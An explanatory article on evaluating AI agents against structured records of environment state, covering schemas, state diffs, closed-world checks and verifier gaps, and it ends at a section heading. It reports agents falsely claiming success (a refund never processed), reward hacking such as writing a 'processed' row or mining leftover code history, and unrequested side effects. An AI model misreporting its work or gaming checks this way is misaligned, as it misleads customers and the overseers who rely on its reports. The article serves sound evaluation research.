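# Structured records of environment state as ground truth for evaluating AI agents

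## Why agent evaluations look past what the agent says

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, running code or operating software. Besides returning text, as a chatbot does, it can book seats, edit files, send emails and update rows in a database. Its environment is everything it can read or change during a task, and may be a live system, a copy of one or a simulation. To evaluate an agent, researchers and developers give it tasks and decide after each attempt whether it succeeded. One way to decide is to use a state record, a structured description of the environment that a program can query, usually in the form of tables with fields and relations. This record is separate from anything the agent writes about its own work.

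An example from airline customer service shows why evaluators want such a record. An agent ends a conversation by telling the customer that it has updated the reservation, with a "refund of $686 processed to your card", but the database contains no refund. Advani (2026) opens *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* with this example and uses the term false success for cases where an agent reports a task as done but the state of the environment shows that it is not. A crash or a refusal would have alerted someone, but here the customer believes the matter is closed, and nobody looks into it until the money fails to arrive.

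Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide published in January 2026, distinguishes between the transcript and the outcome. The transcript is the complete record of one attempt, including messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning. The outcome is the final state of the environment when the attempt ends. An agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. The transcript is still evidence, and its tool results come from the environment rather than the agent. But each result describes one call at one moment, and a later step can undo what the call did.

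Besides asking people, evaluators have two main ways to turn this evidence into a verdict. One is a verifier, a program that queries the record (for example, for a refund under the customer's order number) and returns pass or fail, or a score. The other is an LLM judge, a large language model that reads the material and decides whether the run succeeded. A judge can assess qualities that no table contains, such as tone. But a judge that sees only the transcript relies largely on the agent's account, and Advani found that judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of completion, whether or not the agent had completed anything.

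The two methods often work side by side. For a hypothetical refund to a frustrated customer, Anthropic lists four checks:

- an LLM judge scores whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and kept to the refund policy it had looked up;
- a state check requires a ticket with the status "resolved" and a refund with the status "processed";
- a check on tool calls requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100 dollars and send a confirmation;
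- a limit on the transcript allows at most ten turns.

Only the state check tests the outcome. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines this check formally. Each task consists of a prompt *q*, an initial environment *E*₀, a target final state *G*, a scoring rubric *R* and a verifier *V*. The agent receives only *q* and *E*₀, because the other three would give away the answer. Its actions take the environment from an initial state *s*₀ to a final state *s*<sub>H</sub>, and it succeeds if *s*<sub>H</sub> is in the set of final states acceptable under *G*. For the refund, that set contains the states in which the right refund exists and the other customers' orders are unchanged, regardless of what the agent wrote to the customer.

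### How evaluators have scored agents

Early tests of tool use compared a model's calls with calls that people had written in advance. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) includes 73 APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another) and 314 annotated dialogues containing 753 calls. Li, Zhao and colleagues reset the databases before each test and counted a call as correct if it made the same query or modification as the annotated call and returned the same result. This early test therefore already checked effects on a database, but only one call at a time. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) mainly checks the parsed structure of each call, which lets it scale to thousands of functions. It also includes stateful tasks of several steps.

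Checking an agent's tool calls against a fixed sequence works poorly when a task has more than one solution. One agent may find an order by its number and another by the customer's email address, and both may then issue the same correct refund, but the test would fail at least one of them. Anthropic calls this approach too rigid because agents regularly find valid solutions that the test's designers did not foresee. It recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took.

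Another way to allow for different routes is to check only the final answer. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that an assistant could answer only after several steps of browsing, reading files or calculating. Each has a single correct answer, a number or a few words, and a program checks whether the assistant's answer matches it almost character for character. This suits tasks whose product is an answer, but it doesn't help in the refund case, where the sentence "your refund has been processed" reads the same whether it is true or false. Mialon and colleagues left out actions such as posting a comment or booking a meeting because testing them on real websites would have meant spamming those sites.

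To test actions that change something, benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing agents) needed their own environments and a way to inspect them afterwards. *WebArena* (2023) provides working copies of several kinds of website. It checks information-seeking tasks by matching answers, and tasks that change something by retrieving the relevant site content through a database query, an API call or a page element. *WorkBench* (2024) has five sandbox databases for office work and compares their contents after each run with the one state that a correct run would leave. The paper describes it as the first dataset built for "outcome-centric evaluation", although WebArena had been querying site data ten months earlier. *AndroidWorld* (2024) extends the method to phones. Its validators read files, settings and application databases, and use the screen only when inspecting the state is impractical.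 The paper says that checking state is more accurate and more durable, since a change to an app's appearance breaks a test of the screen more easily than a test of the underlying data. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) brought state comparison to customer-service conversations.

Comparing states lets the agent take any path and recover from its own mistakes. It also reveals damage that no one thought to check for. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports that GPT-4 took a harmful action, such as emailing the wrong person, in 26% of tasks in 2024, compared with 1.9% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. An evaluator who read only the agents' final messages could not have counted these actions reliably.

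*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, presents this history as a progression from valid tool calls to completed tasks to interactive environments, though the dates don't fit that order neatly. WebArena appeared four months before GAIA, and all the methods remain in use. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of 79 benchmarks, sorts them by what decides final acceptance: an answer, a delivered file or other artifact, the state of the environment, or a whole workflow. Dhatri and Yashwanth write in *Executable Ground Truth* that most benchmarks still score the agent's description of its output and not its effect on the world, which seems too strong for the best-known ones. Liang and colleagues compared nine earlier benchmarks with their own and classed five as fully state-based, two as partly state-based and two as not state-based.

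Not every benchmark has moved toward checking outcomes. WebArena Verified, a corrected version of WebArena, replaced the original checks with tests of the agent's response and of the network requests its browser sent. Tests of network requests can reject a valid way of completing a task, much as a list of expected tool calls can. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) reports that its agent, Baya, could bring a website into the correct state without sending the particular request that the new test required, so the researchers kept WebArena's original outcome checks for many tasks.

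### The case for a state record

According to the argument for state records, a program can query a structured record of the environment to establish whether the agent did its task and whether its report of the work is true. The argument rests on seven premises, and removing any one of them weakens the conclusion in a different way.

1. The agent's account cannot settle what happened, and neither can a reader's judgment of that account. This is the reason for keeping a record at all. If a careful judge could tell from the conversation alone that the refund never went through, state checks would still give correct verdicts, but they would be an expensive way to learn what a reading of the transcript had already shown.

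2. The final state carries what matters about how the agent did the task. In Anthropic's example the agent has to verify the customer's identity before it pays. An agent that skips this step can leave exactly the same entry in the refunds table as an agent that takes it. Without this premise, a pass shows that the right result exists and leaves open whether the agent broke a rule to get there. Yao and colleagues allow for this in their own benchmark, where a full score may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful conversation.

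3. The record holds every fact that matters. Some effects of an agent's work never reach a table. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, compares the final database with a reference state in all 507 of its cases, yet it needs further checks for matters such as whether the agent disclosed a hotel's confidential classification. Where facts of this kind are missing, a clean verdict covers only the tables that the evaluator decided to keep.

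4. An evaluator can write success as a query. The state check in Anthropic's example requires a refund with the status "processed" and leaves the amount to a different check, so on its own it would accept a refund of any size. Errors also run the other way. One WorkBench task told the agent to push a meeting back by two hours, which broke a rule in the same prompt against meetings that end after 6 p.m., and the answer key failed any agent that rightly refused. After Styles and Miller had corrected this and other faults, GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57% with no change in the model. When the query is wrong, every row of the record can be accurate and the verdict still false.

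5. Simulated state behaves like the real system. Few evaluators can let an untested agent loose on real customers' money, and the creators of WorkBench avoided live services such as Gmail because these require authentication and change over time. Their sandbox has 500 emails and 300 calendar events, whereas a real inbox has thousands of old messages and spam. The best agent completed 43% of WorkBench tasks in 2024 and 98% in June 2026, a figure that Styles and Miller call "an optimistic estimate of deployed reliability". If the premise fails, the verdict remains true of the simulation and the inference to a working office or airline lapses.

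6. The agent cannot pass the check without doing the task. An agent with write access to the refunds table could insert a row marked "processed" and never send the payment. Researchers call this reward hacking: getting a high score by exploiting how the score works. Anthropic mentions a related shortcut from its internal evaluations, in which Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the history of code changes left over from earlier trials. If agents can do this sort of thing, a rising pass rate may mean only that they have become better at passing.

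7. Evaluators can trust whoever wrote the record. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone apps, the agent itself writes a "status" field into a database when it finishes, and a verifier that relied on this field would be relying on the agent's claim in tabular form. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes a setup with no actual database behind the tools: a language model infers from the tool calls what the database would contain, and an LLM judge decides whether the inferred state meets the goal. The failure of this premise costs the argument most. An untrustworthy record is one more account of the run, and the evaluator is back to choosing whom to believe.

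Catching a false claim requires less than certifying good work. In the airline example, an evaluator can refute the agent with a refunds table that contains every refund and that nobody has altered. An airline that queries its own live database also does not have to consider whether a simulation matches the real system. To certify that the agent served the customer properly, the airline would also need evidence of each required step, facts that may lie outside its tables, and a definition of success that an agent cannot meet without doing so.

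## How a state record is built and queried

To build a state record for an agent test, an evaluator chooses a schema (the record's tables and fields), fills the tables with a starting state, and copies them before and after the agent's run. A program then computes the difference between the two copies and checks whether it meets specified conditions. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) describes these steps for a benchmark of 224 tasks on replicas of four office services: Slack (messaging), Box (files), Linear (project management) and Google Calendar.

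### From a schema to a diff

The schema determines what anyone can later query in the record. Pysklo and colleagues derive their schemas from each service's public specifications and turn every type of object into a table. The Slack schema has tables for users, channels, messages, reactions and files, and each message includes the identifier of its channel. Everything an agent can do to a service then consists of inserting, updating or deleting an entry.

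These schemas can be small. The car-insurance domain of *One Success Isn't Reliability* has 14 tables with 72 rows in total, and its largest domain, an IT and HR help desk at a consulting firm, has 30 tables with 231 rows. Yao and colleagues aimed for the simplest possible schemas in τ-bench, which made it easier to keep the parts consistent and annotate the tasks. The drawback of a small schema is that a verifier cannot detect an effect that no field records.

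The seed, which comes next, is the set of entries that exist when the agent starts. One Box task in Agent-Diff involves two copies of a text file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, one in the history folder and one misfiled in the root folder. The agent has to delete the misfiled copy, read the other and tag it if it mentions Argentina. The seed must therefore contain both copies in those folders, or the agent would have no misfiled copy to delete.

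For each run, Agent-Diff clones the seeded tables into a separate part of a PostgreSQL database, so all runs start from identical entries and cannot affect one another. If only the agent can write to the tables, the evaluator can also attribute every difference between the snapshots to the agent. That condition usually fails on a live system because staff and scheduled jobs write to the same tables. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to τ-bench, deliberately lets the simulated customer change settings such as airplane mode on a simulated phone, so the final state depends on both the agent and the customer.

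With *T* standing for a table, Pysklo and colleagues define the state diff between the two snapshots as follows:

- added: Δ<sub>add</sub> = *T*<sub>after</sub> ∖ *T*<sub>before</sub>
- deleted: Δ<sub>del</sub> = *T*<sub>before</sub> ∖ *T*<sub>after</sub>
- modified: Δ<sub>mod</sub> = {(*x*, *x*′) : *x*.pk = *x*′.pk and *x* ≠ *x*′}

The sign ∖ means "entries in the left-hand table that are not in the right-hand one". The pair (*x*, *x*′) is an entry before and after the run, and pk is its primary key, the field that identifies it, such as an order number. Comparing whole rows would also list a modified entry as added and deleted, because its new version is missing from the earlier snapshot and its old version is missing from the later one. The worked example below compares only the keys to find additions and deletions, so it lists each change once.

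### From a diff to a verdict

A verifier can be an ordinary function. *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates verifiers, specifies one for τ²-bench that takes the messages and the database before and after the run, and returns true or false. The function may refer only to fields that exist in the initial snapshot, and it must return false rather than crash when a field is missing.

Agent-Diff uses declarative assertions, which specify what the diff should contain, while shared code does the lookup. Each assertion specifies the type of change (added, deleted or updated), the table, conditions on the fields, and the number of entries that should match. A condition can require an exact value or only that the field contain a given piece of text, which helps when the agent has to write a message in its own words.

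Assertions alone would not check the rest of the diff. Pysklo and colleagues therefore add a closed-world invariant, which requires that every change in the diff be covered by an assertion unless it affects only fields that the task's author has listed as ignored. Timestamps such as "updated_at" are typically ignored. Any other insertion, deletion or modification counts as a side effect, and the task fails.

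The scoring rule follows from this. Let *A*(τ) be the set of assertions for task τ, let sat(*a*) be 1 if assertion *a* holds and 0 if not, and let clean(τ) be 1 if the diff contains no unexplained change and 0 if it contains any. Then:

- Pass(τ) = clean(τ) if every assertion in *A*(τ) holds, and 0 otherwise
- *s*(τ) = clean(τ) × the sum of sat(*a*) over *A*(τ)
- Score = the sum of *s*(τ) over all tasks, divided by the total number of assertions

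An unfinished task can thus earn partial credit, but one unexpected change reduces its score to zero. The pass rate and the score can rank agents differently. When the agents had no documentation for the services, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.9 and Gemini 3 Flash 73.8, but Grok passed 52% of the tasks and Gemini 67%. The score gives more weight to tasks with many assertions and gives credit for unfinished work. The pass rate is the better measure of how often a customer's request ends correctly.

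### A cancelled order and an 80-dollar refund

Suppose a shop asks an agent to cancel order 1042 and refund its price of 80 dollars. The agent does both, and it also cancels order 1043. The orders table looks like this:

| order_id | customer | total | status before | status after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1042 | Ortiz | 80 | open | cancelled |
| 1043 | Ortiz | 35 | open | cancelled |
| 1044 | Chen | 120 | open | open |

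The refunds table is empty before the run. Afterwards it has one entry:

| refund_id | order_id | amount | method | status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 1042 | 80 | card | processed |

The diff therefore contains three changes:

| Type | Table | Entry | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| added | refunds | 501 | 80 dollars for order 1042, processed |
| modified | orders | 1042 | status from open to cancelled |
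| modified | orders | 1043 | status from open to cancelled |

The task's author has written two assertions, and both hold. One requires exactly one updated entry in the orders table with number 1042 and status "cancelled". The other requires exactly one added entry in the refunds table for order 1042, with amount 80 and status "processed".

A target-only check looks only for the requested results, so the run passes with two points out of two. Under the closed-world invariant, the verifier must also account for order 1043. No assertion covers that order, and "status" is not an ignored field, so the run is not clean and fails with zero points out of two.

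The lost points lower the total score. If a second task has three assertions and the agent satisfies two of them without side effects, the score over both tasks is (0 + 2) / (2 + 3), or 40%. If the agent had left order 1043 alone, the score would have been (2 + 2) / 5, or 80%.

The next table shows these two checks alongside τ-bench's method of comparing against a complete goal state. It leaves out timestamps and automatically generated numbers.

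| What the agent does | Target-only | Goal state | Closed-world diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels 1042, refunds 80 dollars to the card | pass | pass | pass |
| The same, and cancels 1043 | pass | fail | fail |
| Cancels 1042, refunds 80 dollars twice | fail | fail | fail |
| Cancels 1042, refunds 80 dollars as store credit (the customer accepts either) | pass | fail | pass |
| Cancels 1042 and 1043, refunds 80 dollars for 1042, then reopens 1043 | pass | pass | pass |

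The double refund fails even the target-only check, because the second assertion requires exactly one such entry. The store-credit run fails against the goal state because the answer key has "card" in the method field, which the assertions do not check. The run that reopens order 1043 passes every check because the two snapshots contain the same entry for that order.

### Goal states, unit tests and full diffs

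τ-bench's answer key is an entire database. Yao and colleagues annotate each task with the correct write actions and, where the customer asks for information, with the facts the agent must give. The reward is *r* = *r*<sub>action</sub> × *r*<sub>output</sub>. The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal database, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required facts. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, and to know what each option would save. The agent succeeds if its only write is the return of the bottle and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64".

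This design needs exactly one correct outcome per task. If the instructions left the payment method open, two runs could both follow them and end with different databases. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, inspected the tasks with low success rates and rewrote ambiguous instructions. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) obtains its goal state by replay. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the database check in τ²-bench as a match between hashes, short fingerprints computed from the content. The same paper reports a run that failed even though the database matched, because the answer key required a total of 1,628 dollars where the right answer was 708.

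Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench checks only the target state and misses changes to unrelated data. That conflicts with Yao and colleagues' definition, which requires the final database to be identical to the target. A database in which order 1043 is cancelled is not identical to one in which it is open, so the run would fail. The criticism fits the telecom domain of τ²-bench better, because Barres and colleagues score those runs only by assertions on the final state, for example that the customer's phone service is connected. An agent that fixed the connection but also changed a setting that no assertion covers would still pass. Barres and colleagues build the tasks from small faults, each with a function that creates the fault, functions that repair it and functions that test the result. A program confirms that the tests hold after all the repairs and that the task remains unsolved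 until then, which shows that each task is solvable and not already solved.

AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated phone apps, has 750 tasks in 250 scenarios across nine apps. It uses unit tests, small programs that each check one condition. *ProST* (2025) describes its verifier as a set of manually written assertions on the final database. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), the tests cover unintended changes as well as completion. How well they catch unintended changes depends on what each task's writer thought to check. In the refund example, a test checking that only the orders and refunds tables changed would miss the cancellation of order 1043, because the orders table was supposed to change.

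Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, found a gap of this kind in an AppWorld task where the agent has to bill each coworker who still owes money for a work dinner through the payment app Venmo. The tests check which tables changed and whether earlier requests are intact, and they use the receiver to match each new request to an expected share. They do not count the new requests, so a run that bills one coworker twice passes.

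Abrich took correct runs of 48 tasks, built from 16 templates, and repeated the last write in each. The tests passed 39 of the edited runs. In 33 of these, the repetition added no further write, but in the other six, from two templates, it created a duplicate payment request or put the same song in a queue twice. One extra assertion per template, on the number of new entries, caught all six and still passed the correct runs. The tests rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich left out work or entered a wrong value. Abrich wrote the edits by hand after reading the verifiers' code, so the results show that the tests can miss duplicate writes, but not how often agents make such errors.

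Patching one gap in a test can leave others open. In an archived run of the song task, an agent also started playback, which nobody had asked for, and both the original and the patched tests passed the run. A closed-world check would have flagged the playback, as long as the record included the player's state and the author had not listed that state as ignored.

The source of the evidence also affects whether a check catches unintended changes. WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, checks the saved values of the requested fields but relies on a script in the web page to detect other changes. The script sets a flag when the agent touches an unrelated field, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the flag. When Abrich called the verifier once after submission, it passed all 36 runs that had filled in an extra field, although the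 extra value was in the saved record and a diff of that record would have shown it. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark on older desktop software, compares database snapshots in this way for its dental-practice tasks and accepts only the intended changes to rows or fields.

A full diff requires the author to anticipate every legitimate change. If cancelling an order automatically creates an entry in a notifications table, the author has to assert or ignore that entry, or every correct run will fail. Unit tests have the opposite weakness, since they allow any change the author forgets to forbid. When deciding whether an agent is safe to use on customers' orders, it is better to fail some correct runs than to pass incorrect ones, because someone will investigate an unexplained failure but has no reason to look into a false pass.

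### Office software and real computers

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) applies before-and-after comparison to copies of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive. Each copy keeps its state in its own SQLite database, a small database stored in a file, and the software saves a snapshot before every task. The seed data mixes entries the agent must find with irrelevant ones. In one task, the agent has to combine information from a data-sharing request in Gmail, a legal hold in Slack and a customer database in Docs. It should privately message the data's owner instead of sending the data outside the company.

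ClawsBench scores its 44 tasks on two scales. Twenty ordinary tasks use a scale from 0 to 1, and a run succeeds at 0.8 or above. The other 24 test safety and use a scale from −1 to 1, with negative scores for harmful actions such as forwarding confidential data or deleting protected emails. An agent that does nothing on a safety task scores 0. Agent-Diff gives 0 both to an agent that does nothing and to one that completes the task but also deletes a stranger's file. ClawsBench's safety scale separates the two, which seems right for actions that nobody can undo. Among the five best models on one common framework, Li and colleagues found no consistent relation between rankings on success and on safety. These models succeeded in 53% to 63% of ordinary tasks and took unsafe actions in 7% to 23% of safety trials.

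STAGE-Claw, the benchmark whose formal definition of a task appeared in the previous section, runs agents in real computing environments with actual calendar, email, notes and reminder applications. No single database holds all this state, so Liang and colleagues take a different snapshot of each part:

- for files, a hash of every path and its contents;
- for the calendar, a hash of the events in the next 30 days;
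- for reminders and notes, the names or titles;
- for email, the number and status of messages under labels relevant to the task.

These snapshots are used to confirm that an environment comes out the same when it is rebuilt from scratch. They are less detailed than database tables, so a reminder with the right name but the wrong date would look correct in a list of names. A verifier written for each task then checks the files, application entries and formats that the task requires, and awards points under a rubric, which determines how many points an unwanted change loses. A score above 60 counts as a pass on the first attempt.

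In one STAGE-Claw task, an agent wrote a good briefing on competitors but saved its calendar entries as a file and its notes as a text document. The user's calendar and notes applications remained empty, and the run failed. To see how much such cases matter, Liang and colleagues made a version of the benchmark in which agents described the changes in text instead of making them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose from 59.78 to 66.71 and Qwen3.5-Plus's from 59.74 to 64.57. Much of this difference comes from seven of the 80 comparisons, in which the text version scored 77 points higher on average and the paper attributes the gap to failed execution. The experiment covered only two models and 40 tasks, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

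### Origins in symbolic planning

The main ideas predate language models. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published STRIPS, a planning program developed at the Stanford Research Institute. It represents the world as a set of logical statements. Each action has a list of preconditions, a list of statements to delete and a list of statements to add, and all other statements stay the same. Cancelling order 1042 would require the statement "1042 is open", delete it and add "1042 is cancelled". A planner uses such lists to predict the state after an action, and a state diff produces similar lists by comparing the states before and after a run.

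The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues introduced in 1998, gave planning researchers a common notation. It separates the domain, which defines the types of facts and actions, from the problem, which gives the objects, initial state and goal. In an agent test, the domain corresponds roughly to the schema and tools, the objects and initial state to the seed, and the goal to the target. A classical PDDL goal is a target-only check because it lists only the conditions that must hold at the end. A plan that also cancels order 1043 is still valid as long as the goal does not mention that order.

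A check that rules out the extra cancellation must specify what should stay the same. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969, and it became known as the frame problem. An action leaves almost everything unchanged, and listing all of it is impractical. Abrich uses related terms from program specification, where the postcondition describes the requested result and the frame condition restricts all other changes. Agent-Diff's invariant is a frame condition for a whole run, so the test doesn't need a separate assertion for each order that should remain open.

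The invariant's name recalls the closed-world assumption, which Raymond Reiter set out in 1978. Under this assumption, anything that does not follow from the positive facts in a database counts as false. Evaluators rely on it whenever they treat a missing refund entry as proof that no refund exists. This inference requires a complete record, so it is unreliable if some refunds go through another system. Agent-Diff applies a similar default to changes, forbidding any that the author did not list. If the list omits legitimate changes, correct runs fail.

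### Transcripts, event logs and the agent's own picture

In their formal definition of a test, Barres and colleagues distinguish a run's transcript from the state of its environment. They divide the full state into a world state, which is the contents of the agent's and the customer's databases, and a history of actions, observations and messages.

An event log is a chronological list of actions or changes. A known starting state and a complete log are usually enough to reconstruct the final state, but two snapshots do not show the steps between them. If the agent cancels order 1043 and then reopens it, the log has two entries, while a diff of the snapshots from before and after is empty. *One Success Isn't Reliability* has a separate backend state and event log, and its checks can use both. Abrich's audit relied on the counters that AppWorld keeps for each table and increases with every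 write. Such a counter would register the cancellation and reopening of order 1043, but it could not distinguish a refund of 80 dollars from one of 800.

The agent also forms its own picture of the environment from tool results, and that picture can be wrong even when the agent has read every result correctly. According to the instructions in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), a tool may return only "success", leave out fields it saved or hide side effects. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) therefore separates the action, its actual effect and what the agent observes. In its tasks that change a system's state, a tool's reply can be inconclusive whether or not the change took place. The scorer can then check whether the agent finishes correctly, whether it duplicates the effect and whether its report is true.

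In the shop example, the refund tool might create entry 501 and then time out before it replies. As far as the agent can tell, the customer has received nothing. If the agent tries again and the second call succeeds, it may report in good faith that it refunded 80 dollars, but the refunds table will contain two entries and the customer will have received 160 dollars.

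## Checking the agent's claims against the record

If the timeout led to two refunds, the agent's report of an 80-dollar refund may be false. To decide, an evaluator has to extract the claim, translate it into a query of the record, identify the moment it refers to, and separate what was true from what the agent could have seen. Premise 1, that neither the agent's account nor a reader's judgment of it can settle what happened, depends on the results of such checks.

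### From a sentence to a query

Researchers call a language model's false statements hallucinations, but they differ on what the statements have to be false about. Those who study summaries compare a statement with the source text, and those who study question answering compare it with the world. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, cover both cases with a definition that has four parts:

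- a reference world *W* = (*S*, *H*, *R*), where *S* is the set of possible states, *H* is the set of possible histories (instructions, messages and logs), and *R* is the set of rules for which states and histories can occur together;
- a view function *V*, which selects the part of that world available to the model;
- a conflict policy *P*, which determines which source prevails when two disagree;
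- a truth function *T*<sub>W,P</sub>(*x*, *c*), which assigns "true", "false" or "unknown" to a claim *c* made in response to an input *x*.

An output *y* contains a hallucination when *T*<sub>W,P</sub>(*x*, *c*) is false for at least one claim *c* in *C*(*y*), the set of claims in the output. The reference world can be a database, a document or a web page. In one of the paper's examples, an agent says it will click the Submit button on a payment form, but the only buttons in the page's code, which is the reference world, are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel".

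For the shop, the reference world includes the orders and refunds tables, and a sensible policy is that the tables prevail over the tool's replies. After the double refund, the agent's closing message might be checked like this:

| Claim | Query | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I have cancelled order 1042" | Is the status of order 1042 "cancelled"? | true |
| "I have refunded 80 dollars", meaning that such a refund exists | Is there a processed refund of 80 dollars for order 1042? | true |
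| "I have refunded 80 dollars", meaning the total | Do the processed refunds for order 1042 add up to 80 dollars? | false |
| "The money will arrive by Friday" | The tables have no field for this | unknown |

The verdict on the refund therefore depends on how the evaluator translates an ordinary sentence. The evaluator also has to preserve how certain the agent was, since "the refund has probably gone through" is a weaker claim than "the refund has gone through". *Agent-BRACE* (2026) does this for agents that play text-based games. It uses one prompt to have a language model list each claim in the agent's description of the game with a certainty label, such as "certain" or "possible", and another to have the claims compared with the true state of the game. A true claim with a badly chosen label counts as only partially correct, and a claim that cannot be confirmed or refuted from the state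 counts as unverifiable.

Some claims are easier to check against the agent's evidence than against the world. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) sorts claims by their source and gives each source its own treatment:

- for "Alice sent you 3 emails", compare the number with the output of the email search;
- for "no emails were found", confirm that the search returned nothing;
- for a forecast attributed to Reuters, confirm that the agent fetched a Reuters page;
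- for "Alice seems worried about the deadline", label the claim as the agent's inference;
- for a claim with no tool evidence behind it, label it as ungrounded.

These checks establish whether the agent had grounds for what it wrote, but not whether a prediction, such as that interest rates will rise, is correct or whether the search covered the right mailbox.

The query also has to run against the right version of the record. *No Trace, No Claim* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a database that records on March 1 that one account first contacted another on February 9. On March 10, someone corrects the contact date. If the correction overwrites the old entry, nobody can later check a claim about what the database contained on March 1. Zhang's system, TGMS, therefore keeps earlier versions of each entry and when the database recorded them.

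TGMS also records whether a result is complete. In one run, a query found 343 rows but returned only the first page of 100, and the model reported "100 reachable accounts". The number matched the rows the model had received, so a check against those rows would have passed it. TGMS marks the page as incomplete, and a gate rejects any claim about the whole result that depends on it. In a test with 282 runs, Zhang found at least one unsupported claim in 21 of the 220 answers the system gave without such a gate. With the gate, it gave 199 answers and none contained an unsupported claim, as the gate is designed to ensure. Only about 55% of those 199 answers were correct, because an agent can faithfully report the result of the wrong query.

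### What was true and what the agent could see

The agent that reported 80 dollars could not have known that the first call had gone through. An agent that received two confirmations and still reported a single refund would have made a different mistake. The database is identical in both cases, so an evaluator has to compare the claim with what the tools returned as well as with the database.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which the experimenter controls both the reference world and the model's view of it. Its worlds are small grid games, chess positions and Linux file systems. For the file systems, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write 529 questions about 132 recorded runs of an agent doing software tasks, using changes in the file system as ground truth. The tested models received the terminal output up to some point in the run. This output shows only part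 of the file system, and the models had to answer in a fixed format that a program could score.

GPT-5.5 answered 0.9% of the questions about values visible in the output incorrectly, and 23.1% of those where the correct answer was "cannot determine". For Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, the error rates were 9.5% and 39.4%. The models were answering questions about another agent's run rather than their own, and the test relies on GPT-5.4's judgment of which questions had a clear answer. Even so, the gap suggests that a model can read tool results almost perfectly and still assert things that the results leave open. After the timeout, the agent would have been accurate if it had said that it could not confirm whether the first refund had gone through.

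### False success in customer service and phone apps

Advani measured how often agents report success after failing. One part of the study uses 9,876 conversations from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, with agents based on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark had scored 8,146 of them as successes and 1,730 as failures.

To sort the failures, Advani checked the agent's last message for two sets of phrases. The first set claims completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set", and the second admits failure or hands the user off, such as "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human". A failed run counts as a false success if the message matches only the first set, as an honest failure if it matches only the second, and as ambiguous if it matches both or neither. There were 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous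 cases. In a sample of 200 runs that excluded ambiguous cases, human labels agreed with this method 91.5% of the time (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86).

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

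The last three columns are shares of failures, and the figure for retail is 48% in the paper's text. False successes make up about 6% of all runs, the more useful figure for a company deciding how many conversations to review. As a share of failures, they ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that the requested action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had.

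Advani's label combines the wording of one message with a verdict on the whole task, so it can classify a true statement as false. Suppose the agent in the shop refunds the 80 dollars, cancels order 1043 by mistake, and ends with "your refund has been processed". The label counts this as a false success because the run fails and the message matches a completion phrase, even though the refund exists. A mistake in the benchmark's answer key would have the same effect. The problem appears limited, since human reviewers who read the full conversations confirmed 92 of the 100 sampled false successes. Querying the record for the refund itself would avoid the problem.

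In telecom, where the figure is low, the simulated customer can look at the phone and see whether the connection works. Advani suggests that this kind of independent check may discourage false success, but treats the pattern as an observation, not as evidence of a cause. Telecom is the only domain of its kind in the data and has just 15 false successes. The scoring also differs, since only retail runs have to match a complete goal database. An agent that does what it claims but also makes an unrelated change therefore counts as a false success in retail, but may pass in telecom.

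The agent's status field for AppWorld's phone apps contains either "success" or "fail", so Advani did not need to interpret any wording. The study uses published runs of two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail" and excludes two others that never did. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a status, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success". According to the paper's counts, the two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times in all, so about 71% of those reports were false.

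These runs used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which date from 2023 and 2024. Current models fail far less often on such tasks, so the rate is a poor guide to how reliable their reports are. The AppWorld data are more useful for confirming that false success also occurs in coding agents and can be identified without a researcher having to interpret a polite closing message.

### Judges that see only the transcript

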